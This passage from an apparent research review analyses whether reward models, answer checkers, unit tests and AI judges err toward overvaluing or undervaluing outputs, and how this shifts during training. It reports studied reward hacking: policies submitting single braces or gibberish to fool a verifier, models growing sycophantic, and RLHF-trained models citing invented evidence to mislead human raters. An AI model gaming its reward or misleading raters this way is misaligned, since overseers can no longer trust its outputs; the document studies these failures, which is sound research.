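| AceMath-7B-RM | School mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | School mathematics | 21.6% | 32.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Programming | 53.0% | 23.3% |

AceMath undervalues answers far more often than it overvalues them. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside roughly 750 correct and 750 corrupted mathematics answers, and AceMath's error rates on them work out to about 293 false negatives and 15 false positives.

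But this direction depends on setting the threshold at zero. If the scores of correct and wrong answers were both normally distributed with the same spread, a lower threshold would give AceMath error rates of about 12% in each direction. The same calculation gives about 27% for the Llama model. AceMath would then be the better scorer, but with too high a threshold. The 39.2% would not matter for best-of-N, which uses only the ranking of the scores.

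The low false positive rate also depends on how the researchers produced the wrong answers. A solution with one altered number may contradict its own working, which makes the error easier to catch than a plausible mistake that a language model makes on its own. AceMath might accept more than 2% of the mistakes that language models make on their own.

### Answer checkers mostly reject, and unit tests mostly accept

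Gupta and Joshi conclude in their survey that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, not on its family of verifiers. For example, answer checkers and unit tests are both ordinary programs, but they usually err in opposite directions.

An answer checker compares a final answer with an answer key. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers on a strong open model's answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but on average the checkers accepted only 86% of correct answers. That share fell to 78% on one of the harder datasets and to below 60% on general science questions. Checkers can fail to recognise that 0.5π and 90° are the same angle, or that 180 minutes is 3 hours.

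The 99% figure is the checkers' precision, which does not directly give their false positive rate. If 800 of 1,000 answers are correct and a checker accepts 688 of those 800, it could also accept 6 of the 200 wrong answers, or 3%, and still have a precision above 99%. Even then, the checkers would err mostly by rejecting correct answers, since they miss 14% of them.

Xu and colleagues studied why a checker rejects correct answers. The most common reason was a difference in language, as when the answer or the key contains words, followed by differences in formatting and notation. They counted a rejected answer as correct only if two AI judges both accepted it. AI judges often accept wrong answers, which could have inflated the count, but the researchers inspected 200 of the answers they had counted as correct and found only one mistake. They examined no answers that the checker had accepted,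 so they could not have found any false positives.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided the need for a judge by taking answers from answer keys and rewriting them in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Any rejection of a rewritten answer is therefore a false negative. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were designed to handle. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one checker's failures. Language models do not write all of these variants equally often, so these figures do not estimate how often the checkers reject a model's correct answers.

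Xin also found that one of the four checkers accepts some wrong answers. It allows a numerical difference of 0.01%, so if the correct answer is 10,000, it accepts 10,001. When Xin tested answers that were off by one, this checker rejected all of them when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or more. The other three checkers rejected them at every size. A single line of code can therefore reverse the direction of a checker's errors on some inputs.

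Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so a faulty program passes if none of the inputs exposes the fault. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests, which lowered the measured success rates of language models by as much as 28.9%. They also cite a study of another set, MBPP, where the original tests accepted 15.3% of samples that a longer set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those samples were wrong, so the longer set also rejected some correct programs.

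Tests for larger software projects have similar gaps. In an audit that the survey describes, an automated attacker searched for incorrect patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. This is the share of tasks for which a deliberate search found a wrong patch that passes, so the share of ordinary wrong patches that pass could be much lower.

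The two kinds of checker err in opposite directions because one requires more than the designer does and the other requires less. An answer key in effect requires the correct answer to be written in a particular way, so it is too strict. Unit tests check only a few inputs, but the designer wants correct behaviour on all of them, so the tests are too lenient. Armstrong's examples of conservative scores and fragile values followed the same pattern.

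It also explains why it matters who builds the checker. The same audit found that when language models wrote the tests for software repairs, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution. These tests required something that a correct program need not do. Even formal proof checking can err in both directions. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but the statement may not express the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five theorem-proving benchmarks that found some statements too easy to prove, which inflates scores, and others impossible to prove, which lowers them.

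### AI judges usually accept too much

The best comparison for AI judges comes from a study, cited by Gupta and Joshi, in which a rule-based checker and an AI verifier marked answers to the same 500 mathematics problems (MATH-500). The rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. The AI verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so it made both kinds of error more often, with the larger increase in wrong answers accepted.

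Judges that apply a written list of criteria, or rubric, show the same tendency. The survey reports that a weak rubric judge, measured against a panel of leading models, had 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives on medical questions, and 19.8% and 4.4% on science questions. The panel also consists of AI models, so these figures exclude any errors it shares with the judge.

*SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of solutions to mathematics and general reasoning problems. For its three best judges, 60–65% of errors were wrong answers accepted as correct. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent operating a computer finished its task. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall and two to one among the strongest judges. These are shares of errors, so they would change with the proportion of failed attempts in the data.

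*OSReward* also proposes that the judges relied much more on the agent's own account of its actions than on the screenshots, so they tended to pass failed attempts that ended with a claim of success.

Combining judges does little to remove this tendency, because their errors are correlated. A majority vote of Jain and colleagues' 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of invalid feedback. Lowering the threshold for rejection to four objections raised this to only 30.9%, while the panel still accepted 95.5% of valid feedback.

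Some measurements cannot detect a tendency that the judges share. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* compares 60 judge designs on 600 answers. When at least 90% of the designs agreed about an answer, as they did for 553 answers, their verdict was used as the correct label. If nearly all the judges accepted a wrong answer, it would be labeled correct, and the judges that accepted it would be scored as right.

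Individual judges can also err toward undervaluing. In *OSReward*, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku were in a smaller group of strict judges that caught more failures but rejected more successes. *UDHRBench* (2026) tested whether judges could recognise answers that violate human rights. Grok, Gemini and Fanar, an Arabic-focused model, missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers, while ChatGPT did the opposite. The benchmark calls a missed violation a false negative, but for a reward it is an overvaluation, because the judge approved an answer it should have marked down.

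The prompt changes the size of the imbalance. Under one prompt, Fanar missed 14 violations for each acceptable answer it wrongly flagged, and under another it missed 20. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the ratio fell to about five. So even a finding about one judge on one task may apply only to the prompt the researchers used.

### Process reward models and unbalanced labels

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on PRMBench, a benchmark of reasoning steps with known errors. The paper's accuracy figures give the following error rates.

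| Model | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 78.8% | 4.5% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 69.3% | 4.6% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 49.1% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 17.1% |
| GenPRM-7B | 26.1% | 47.8% |

Four of the five accept wrong steps much more often than they reject correct ones, and GenPRM-7B does the reverse. The original *PRMBench* (2025) paper also reports that most open process reward models favour positive verdicts.

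Agrawal and colleagues trace this to training data that contains far more correct steps than wrong ones. In PRM800K, a widely used collection of human labels for the steps of mathematics solutions, 73.1% of steps are correct, although only 14.2% of complete solutions are. One wrong step makes a whole solution wrong, so even failed solutions contain many correct steps.

A simple example shows how this could produce the errors in the table. Suppose a model reduces each step to one number. Within each group of steps, the number is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is +0.75 for correct steps and −0.75 for wrong ones. If half the training steps were correct, a well-trained model would rate a step as more likely correct than not whenever its number was above 0. It would accept 23% of wrong steps and reject 23% of correct ones.

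When 73.1% of steps are correct, the odds that a step is correct are 2.7 to 1 before the model looks at it. The dividing line moves down to −0.67, and the model now accepts 47% of wrong steps and rejects 8% of correct ones. It distinguishes correct steps from wrong ones as well as before, but it needs more evidence to reject a step.

On steps like those in its training data, this model's probabilities are accurate, so its errors are of the Berkson type. The errors no longer cancel out at each score when the mix of correct and incorrect steps changes. If only half of the steps in a new set are correct, steps that the model rates 50% likely to be correct are correct only 27% of the time.

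Agrawal and colleagues trained a model on matched pairs, each with one correct and one wrong continuation of the same partial solution, so that correct and wrong steps appeared equally often. The share of wrong steps the model accepted fell from 69.3% to 47.1%. This fits the explanation that imbalance in the training data leads models to accept wrong steps, but they also introduced harder wrong steps and trained on the pairs in order of difficulty, so the improvement may not come from the balance alone.

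Unbalanced labels cannot account for every result. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, errs in the same direction as three of the four specialised step scorers. Some process reward models also lean strongly towards rejection. On *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 57.1% of wrong steps and rejected 9.2% of correct ones, while Skywork-PRM-7B accepted 7.0% and rejected 77.3%. Both models do the same job in the same subject, so the type of scorer and the task cannot explain the difference. *Socratic-PRMBench* suggests that the way developers construct the training data may be responsible.

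In medicine, *MedPRMBench* (2026) found that even strong general-purpose models were too strict. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were more likely to flag a correct step as wrong than to miss a wrong one. A specialised medical scorer, Med-PRM-Reward, recognised 83.8% of wrong steps but only 39.9% of correct ones. By contrast, two medical language models, HuatuoGPT-o1 and Meditron3-8B, strongly favoured accepting steps.

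*MedPRMBench* measured these rates only within solutions that contained an error. A judge that marks down a whole solution after detecting one mistake would look strict on such data because it would also reject the correct steps, but it might accept nearly every step of a correct solution.

### Video scorers can be too high or too low

People and models can rate generated videos on the same scale, so the sign of the difference shows whether a model scores too high or too low. *RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared video ratings from two general-purpose models with human ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5. On 240 videos with an average human rating of 3.65, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average was between 0.55 and 1.10 points too high, depending on how the researchers asked for and calculated the score. On another set of about 1,000 videos, Gemini-3.1-Pro's average was 0.40 points too low.

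Giving Gemini a rubric raised the correlation between its ratings and human ratings from 0.49 to 0.59, but also lowered Gemini's average rating to 0.58 points below the human average. A scorer can therefore get better at telling good outputs from bad ones while its average error grows.

The average error is also a poor guide to how often a scorer overvalues. In one set-up, Qwen's scores averaged 4.75 with a standard deviation of only 0.20. A scorer that gave every video 4.75 would overvalue every video that people rated 4 or lower and undervalue every video they rated 5. How often it overvalued would therefore depend on the share of videos that people rated 5.

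Tang and colleagues also examined six existing video reward models. VideoReward and VideoScore-v1.1 gave mostly low scores, while VisionReward and VideoScore-v2 gave many scores near the top of the scale. These models use different scales, which the researchers converted to a range of 1 to 5. A different conversion could raise or lower a model's scores, so these results are weaker evidence about direction than those for Qwen and Gemini, which rated videos directly on the human scale.

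### Length, presentation and unfamiliar answers

Open-ended answers have no clear zero point for measuring error, but researchers can test which features raise a score without making the answer better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added a fixed piece of harmless padding to answers and measured how much it biased the judges' verdicts. On its scale, the bias was 0.547 for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models. Because the padding adds nothing useful, a judge that favors it is overvaluing the padded answer relative to the original.

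*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews earlier evidence of the same kind. AI judges favour longer answers more than people do, and they also favour answers they wrote themselves. Fake references and rich formatting sway both AI and human judges. A reward model trained on the choices of people who prefer rich formatting can learn that preference without making any error in predicting their choices. Whether this is overvaluation depends on whether the designer wants the model to reward what people choose or what is actually better.

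AI judges can accept a response just because it looks like reasoning. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers gave judges only a single symbol or a generic opening such as "Let's solve this step by step". Llama-3-70B accepted these empty responses 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. The researchers chose the responses to fool the judges, so the figures show how large overvaluation can be, not how often it occurs on ordinary answers.

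A scorer can favour some feature without overvaluing answers on the whole. If a reward model adds a point to every long answer, and half of the answers are long, then after centring it overvalues the long answers and undervalues the short ones by half a point each. Likewise, a judge that wrongly prefers one of two answers overvalues that answer relative to the other and undervalues the other by the same amount. A benchmark of such comparisons can show which features a scorer overrates, but not whether the scorer is too generous or too harsh.

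Overrating familiar features therefore goes together with underrating good answers that lack them. The clearest examples come from mathematics. In *SLMJury*, judges sometimes rejected correct solutions that used uncommon notation or a non-standard derivation. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers miss more correct answers when the answers are diverse or unusual, and when a stronger model wrote them. Some recent methods use no verifier and instead reward a model according to the probability it assigns to the reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report that these methods give too little credit to correct answers worded differently from the reference.

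Difficulty has a similar effect. In a study cited in the survey, an AI verifier without an answer key rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Part of this difference could be a reasonable response to base rates. If few answers to a hard problem are correct, a verifier needs stronger evidence to accept one, so it will reject more of the correct answers. The same shrinkage makes a calibrated score undervalue the best outputs.

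These results concern answers that someone can prove correct despite their unusual form. Dialects and original ideas are unfamiliar in a broader way, and people may disagree about their value. The evidence from notation and derivations gives some reason to expect reward models to undervalue outputs that contain them, but it isn't enough to estimate by how much.

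## How does the balance of errors change as a policy trains?

Most measurements of error direction use a fixed set of outputs. A policy's outputs change as it trains, so they soon differ from the ones researchers used to measure the scorer's errors. The scorer's error rates can then change even if the scorer stays the same.

Suppose a deterministic verifier accepts 10% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of correct ones. The policy starts out right half the time on some prompt. Training then multiplies the odds of an accepted output by 10 or 100. Under the usual KL penalty, these factors correspond to a β of 0.43 or 0.22.

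| Boost to accepted outputs | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | False positives per 1,000 outputs | False negatives per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | 10% | 50 | 50 |
| 10 times | 83% | 53% | 1.1% | 91 | 9 |
| 100 times | 89% | 92% | 0.1% | 99 | 1 |

The errors are balanced at first, but overvaluations outnumber undervaluations by 100 to 1 by the end of training, even though the policy improves. This happens because training increases the probability of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts and decreases the probability of correct outputs that it rejects.

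This happens only if the errors are tied to particular outputs or kinds of output. If they were random on each check, both rates would stay at 10%, and rising accuracy would shift the balance towards false negatives.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a rule for predicting such shifts. It studies sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's belief even when it is wrong. To a first approximation, training increases sycophancy if agreeing has a positive covariance with the learned reward under the starting policy, meaning that answers that agree score higher on average than answers that don't.

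The same reasoning extends to errors. When training with a KL penalty begins, the mean error changes in the direction of

Cov(e, r̂) = Var(e) + Cov(e, r*)

Under classical error, the second term is zero, so the mean error rises. Under Berkson error, the whole covariance is zero, so the mean error does not change at first. If a scorer understates the differences between outputs, for example by scoring each output at half its true reward, the covariance is negative and the mean error falls. A developer who knows the true reward of a sample of the starting policy's outputs can therefore estimate, before training, which way the mean error will initially move, but not how it will change once the policy finds new kinds of output.

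### Models that reward themselves

The most detailed measurements of drift come from Tan and colleagues, who studied models that supply their own rewards. In one widely used method, the model answers a question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1. Another method rewards each answer according to the share of answers that agree with it. Neither method needs an answer key, but both reward a mistake that the model confidently repeats.

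They track three quantities:

- **Noise** is the average absolute difference between the reward and the true reward.
- **Coupling** is 1 minus the average absolute difference between the reward used in training and the reward that the policy's own answers alone would have produced. It is 1 when a model marks itself by its own majority vote.
- **Skew** is, as before, the ratio of under-reward to over-reward minus the p/(1 − p) expected from symmetric noise at accuracy p. A negative value means that errors lean towards over-reward.

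An invented example shows how majority voting could produce negative skew. Before training, the model's most common answer is right on half of the questions, where 50% of its answers are correct. It is wrong on the other half, where 20% of its answers are correct and 40% share the same wrong answer. Training then concentrates the model on its most common answer to each question.

| Stage | Average reward | Accuracy | Over-rewarded answers | Under-rewarded answers | Under-reward ÷ over-reward | Ratio under symmetric noise | Skew |
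|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 45% | 35% | 20% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.54 | −0.04 |
| Middle | 85% | 50% | 40% | 5% | 0.13 | 1.00 | −0.88 |
| Late | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The under-rewarded answers disappear because the model stops giving them. By the end, every answer earns full reward and half are wrong.

The table leans towards over-reward because it pools questions that the model gets right with questions on which it is confidently wrong. Tan and colleagues define skew for a single question, and on that definition majority voting can never have negative skew. When the vote is wrong, the ratio of under-reward to over-reward is the share of correct answers, p, divided by the share of the winning wrong answer. This ratio is at least p/(1 − p), because the winning wrong answer cannot be more common than all wrong answers together.

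Tan and colleagues tested each quantity separately by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on synthetic arithmetic problems. They started from correct rewards and altered them in controlled ways. Flipping more rewards slowed learning, lowered the final accuracy and eventually made training collapse. At the same noise level, accuracy was lower when more of the errors were over-rewards. Stronger coupling helped when the majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong.

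They then let models reward themselves on the same problems, without adding errors. Noise built up during training, and the errors drifted towards over-reward. Using the model as a judge weakened the coupling overall, but it could remain strong on wrong answers.

Majority voting raised average accuracy from 41.5% to 57.4%. But the share of problems for which at least one of 16 answers was correct fell from 89.2% to 60.2%. The model had evidently stopped producing correct answers to many problems it could sometimes solve before. Training with an answer key raised the same share to 95.5%, so reinforcement learning does not have to cause this loss.

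In a further experiment, Tan and colleagues corrected some of the majority vote's errors during training:

| Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of false positives | 66.6% |
| 30% of false positives | 75.4% |
| 50% of false positives | 83.1% |
| All false positives | 96.0% |
| All false negatives | 74.8% |

They conclude that over-reward is the main obstacle for self-rewarding models. The result does not show how much worse one false positive is than one false negative, because the two were not equally common. When the vote is wrong, the winning wrong answer is at least as common as the correct one, so correcting all the false positives changes at least as many rewards as correcting all the false negatives. The experiment with constant noise compares the two kinds of error more fairly.

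Gupta and Joshi describe other majority-vote studies that show why the drift can be hard to foresee. In one, only 37% of the majority answers were correct when training began, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because the wrong answers were so varied that few matched the wrong majority. As a model settles on a single wrong answer, more of its answers match the majority and are wrongly rewarded. In another study, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 training steps, while the rewards kept rising.

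### AI judges and stronger models

A separate AI judge has no built-in link to the policy's confidence, but a better policy's mistakes can still be harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a result from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 language models judged one another's solutions without an answer key. The verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B, so its false positive rate rose from 32% to 83%.

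The comparison used only problems that every model got wrong at least once, so the stronger model's wrong answers did not come from harder problems. Zhou and colleagues attribute the change to the kinds of mistakes the models make. Weak models' solutions often contradict themselves, which makes them easy for the verifier to reject. Strong models tend to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. The verifiers' acceptance rate for correct solutions was already high and rose slightly with stronger models.

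The false positive rate can rise while the number of false positives falls. If the weaker model were wrong on 500 of 1,000 problems and the stronger one on 100, the verifier would wrongly accept about 160 solutions from the weaker model and 83 from the stronger one.

Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not one model at different stages of training, so Gupta and Joshi call a similar drift in checkers with an answer key "a hypothesis". Drift may be smaller with these checkers, since a persuasive argument for a wrong answer does not make that answer match the key.

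Evidence from within training runs is mixed. The survey describes one study in which a weak AI judge marked medical answers against a rubric. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. In a programming study, incomplete tests let some wrong programs pass, but the amount of false-positive reward did not grow over 800 steps.

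Huang and colleagues saw the balance of errors change suddenly rather than gradually. They trained a small language model to verify mathematics answers, which improved its accuracy on a fixed test set. When they used this verifier to train a policy, its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's marks for about 450 iterations, then rose sharply while GPT-4o's marks fell. The policy had learned to submit a single character, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish. With another verifier, which produced its verdict without first writing out reasoning, the average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

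A measurement taken at iteration 400 would have missed this failure. A verifier can also have flaws that a policy has not yet exploited. The untrained version of Huang and colleagues' verifier caused no trouble while training the policy, but in a separate test it accepted 23.6% of "answers" made up of empty symbols. They suspect that their policy was too weak to find the flaw.

### Human raters

Reward models learn from people, so it matters whether training also makes wrong answers more convincing to people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that it does in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They compared models before and after RLHF on questions about long passages (QuALITY) and programming problems (APPS). Human raters had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge each program.

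| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 | 59% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 | 50% |
| APPS, two simplest unit tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 | 62% |

The paper's abstract gives the rises as "24.1%" and "18.3%", but these are percentage points. Wen and colleagues counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise cannot come from a change in which questions it got wrong. The trained models were barely more likely to answer correctly, but they cited invented evidence more convincingly and wrote harder-to-read programs that still passed the raters' own tests.

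Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later questioned these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They reviewed the code and found what they consider major bugs, which made the training setup unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. They acknowledge in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that their evidence "is not comprehensive". The original figures are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but a failed replication of one experiment does not show that the effect never occurs.

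*Machine Bullshit* (2025) is consistent with the original study. After RLHF, the share of a model's responses that received the top rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. Misleading language also became more common, including unverified claims and statements that are literally true but give a false impression. On questions about politics, vague, evasive wording increased most, by about 9.8%. Ratings and misleading language can therefore rise together, but this paper did not measure how often raters accept wrong answers.

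### Answer checkers and stronger models

With rule-based answer checkers, the balance seems to shift the other way, toward undervaluing, because they reject a larger share of correct answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues found that one popular checker accepted only about 92% of correct answers from two models that reason at length before answering, a much lower share than for weaker models. They explain that the stronger models solve complex problems that weaker ones cannot, and that the checker has more trouble recognising the answers to those problems.

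The number of undervaluations then grows because the policy gives more correct answers and the checker rejects a larger share of them. If a policy's accuracy rose from 30% to 80% while the checker's false negative rate rose from 3% to 8%, the checker would wrongly reject 9 of every 1,000 answers at first and 64 later.

This comparison, like the one by Zhou and colleagues, is between different models. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with a rule-based checker, the checker's rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's marks throughout. One likely reason is that a policy can learn to write answers in a form the checker accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe studies in which one policy switched to Chinese to get past a checker that rejected English, and another learned to put its final answer in the box the checker looked for. Training against a checker can therefore reduce how often it undervalues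 common answers, even if a more capable policy also writes new answers that the checker undervalues.

False negatives still did harm, however. Huang and colleagues added an AI model that re-examined answers the checker had rejected. This raised the policy's best average accuracy on mathematics tests from 55.0% to 57.3%, and further training with the checker alone did not close the gap. On general science questions, where the checker accepted only 47% of correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points.

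AI judges also reject correct answers more often when problems are harder, partly because judges without an answer key often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On a hard set of problems, Zhou and colleagues found that the judge's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of false negatives. If developers give a policy harder problems as it improves, a judge's false positive and false negative rates could both rise.

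### Why undervaluation can persist

Developers are more likely to discover overvaluation than undervaluation, because a trained policy often produces overvalued outputs and rarely produces undervalued ones. People who check the policy's work will see the overvalued outputs and can relabel them.

Organisation theorists call this pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) uses it to explain why people and organisations can appear to avoid risk and resist change. People who have an unusually bad first experience with an option avoid it and never find out that it is better than it seemed, while those who have an unusually good one return and learn that it is worse. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the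 theory to cases where people try a poorly rated option less often but do not avoid it completely.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove a statistical version. An experimenter repeatedly chooses which of several options to test next, under two conditions. First, a higher average so far never makes the experimenter less likely to choose an option. Second, if the experimenter does not choose an option, its past results do not affect which of the others gets chosen. Each option's average result is then, in expectation, no higher than its true value, and strictly lower if the option's own results affect how often the experimenter tests it.

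Their smallest example has only three tests. Suppose options A and B each succeed half the time. The experimenter tests each once, then gives the third test to whichever did better, choosing A if they tie. B has four equally likely histories:

| First test of A | First test of B | Who gets the third test? | Expected final average for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | A | 1 |
| Failure | Success | B | 0.75 |
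| Success | Failure | A | 0 |
| Failure | Failure | A | 0 |

B's expected average is 0.4375, below its true value of 0.5, because only a lucky first result can lead to another test, which tends to lower the average. A's expected average is also 0.4375.

This is consistent with the optimizer's curse, which occurs in the same example. Whichever option finishes with the higher average has an expected average of 0.6875, which is too high. In *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) prove that testing promising options more often biases the average for any given option downwards, while reporting the option that did best biases the reported average upwards. Ending the experiment when results look good also biases averages upwards, so the net bias can have either sign.

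Shin and colleagues also give a formula for the bias in the average for an option named in advance:

bias = −Cov(average result, number of tests) / expected number of tests

The bias is negative whenever better results go together with more tests.

Applying this to reward models is an inference rather than a measured result, with kinds of output as the options and fresh human labels as the tests. Suppose two kinds of answer are equally good and equally common under the starting policy, but the reward model scores one 1 point too high and the other 1 point too low. With β = 0.5, people labeling 1,000 answers from the trained policy would see about 982 of the overvalued kind and 18 of the undervalued kind.

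Suppose those labels fully correct the overvaluation but leave the score of the undervalued kind unchanged. After retraining, the undervalued kind makes up about 12% of answers, enough for people to notice and correct its score. With β = 0.1, that kind would appear in only about one in 22,000 answers, and the error could last indefinitely. A weaker KL penalty therefore makes undervaluation more persistent in this example.

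Real reward models differ from this example in several ways. If developers never retrain the reward model, new labels correct neither kind of error. If they do retrain it, labels for one kind of answer can change the scores of other kinds, which could correct or worsen an undervalued kind's score without anyone seeing an answer of that kind. The theorem by Nie and colleagues also concerns averages of unbiased results, whereas human labels can repeat the mistake that caused the error. Developers can also collect labels on outputs from sources other than the current policy, such as earlier policies or human writers.

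Researchers have measured one part of the mechanism, the loss of correct answers that a scorer fails to reward. In one majority-vote study that Gupta and Joshi describe, three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while their single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose. An audit of only the trained models' answers would have missed most of the correct answers they had stopped giving.

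## Do overvaluation and undervaluation do equal damage?

The less common error can do more damage. Suppose a developer uses a yes-or-no verifier to choose one of several answers. Rejecting a correct answer does little harm if another of the answers is also correct, but a wrong answer that the verifier accepts may be the one the user sees. Agrawal and colleagues formalize this intuition in a theorem about best-of-N sampling.

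### A ceiling on selection

Let p be the share of a policy's answers to a prompt that are correct, α the verifier's false positive rate and γ its false negative rate. The verifier accepts an answer with probability

q = p(1 − γ) + (1 − p)α

where the first term covers correct answers and the second covers wrong ones. If a developer draws N answers and picks at random among those the verifier accepts, there will be at least one to pick from with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. This approaches 1 as N grows, so the accuracy of the chosen answer approaches the share of accepted answers that are correct:

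p(1 − γ) / (p(1 − γ) + (1 − p)α)

With no false negatives, the ceiling is p/(p + (1 − p)α), which is below 1 whenever the verifier accepts any wrong answers. For example, if p is 0.3 and α is 0.2, then out of 100 answers the verifier accepts all 30 correct ones and 14 of the 70 wrong ones. The ceiling is 30/44, or about 68%, however many answers the developer draws. Reducing α to 0.05 raises it to about 90%. With no false positives, the ceiling is 100% as long as the verifier accepts some correct answers.

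The table shows the accuracy of the chosen answer when p is 0.3, assuming the developer picks at random if the verifier rejects every answer.

| Answers compared | Accepts 20% of wrong answers, rejects no correct ones | Accepts no wrong answers, rejects 20% of correct ones | Accepts no wrong answers, rejects 80% of correct ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 61% | 69% | 42% |
| 16 | 68% | 99% | 72% |
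| 64 | 68% | over 99.9% | 99% |

With 16 answers, a verifier that rejects four in five correct answers already does better than one that rejects no correct answers but accepts one in five wrong ones.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false negatives only slow progress, but this holds only when there are no false positives. If α is 0.2, raising γ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the ceiling from 68% to 52%. Writing the ceiling as odds shows how the two errors combine:

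odds that the chosen answer is correct = p/(1 − p) × (1 − γ)/α

Reducing α from 0.2 to 0.1 doubles these odds, while reducing γ from 0.2 to 0.1 multiplies them by only 1.125. False positives therefore matter more when both error rates are low. False negatives also matter a lot for a verifier that rejects nearly everything, because reducing γ from 0.9 to 0.8 also doubles the odds.

Agrawal and colleagues also used their old and new process reward models to train a small policy with GRPO. The new model accepted fewer wrong steps but rejected more correct ones, 12.7% instead of 4.6%. With it, the policy's accuracy on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) was 42.5% instead of 31.2%. The policy also did better on two other test sets, slightly worse on two, and solved nothing on a sixth with either model. We would expect the new model to help if false positives do more damage than false negatives,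 but also if the two do equal damage, because its Youden's index was higher, 0.40 instead of 0.26.

### Why training can average errors out

The ceiling disappears in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026). The paper treats each prompt as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and discovers their rewards by trying them. Here the options are kinds of answer, some correct and some wrong. The verifier errs at random, independently for each answer.

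The average reward gap between correct and wrong answers is then Youden's index, J = 1 − α − γ, which GRPO divides by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. In the simplest version, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, the share of wrong answers, w, changes at the rate

dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate. The other factors are all positive, so the direction depends only on the sign of J. If J is positive, wrong answers die out and the policy reaches full accuracy, whatever the mix of false positives and false negatives. If J is zero, training has no overall direction, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. A lower positive J only makes training slower. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier.

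A verifier with α = 0.2 and no false negatives has a J of 0.8. When p is 0.3, best-of-N can reach only 68% accuracy with this verifier, but according to this theory, training reaches 100%. The results differ because best-of-N gets only one verdict on each answer, and nothing later corrects a wrong acceptance. During training, the policy repeatedly produces the same kind of wrong answer, and the verifier accepts it only one time in five. Correct answers are rewarded every time, so over many draws they earn more reward on average.

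If the errors were independent, a developer using best-of-N could get the same benefit by checking every answer five times. A wrong answer would pass all five checks about once in 3,000 times, and the ceiling would rise to 99.9%.

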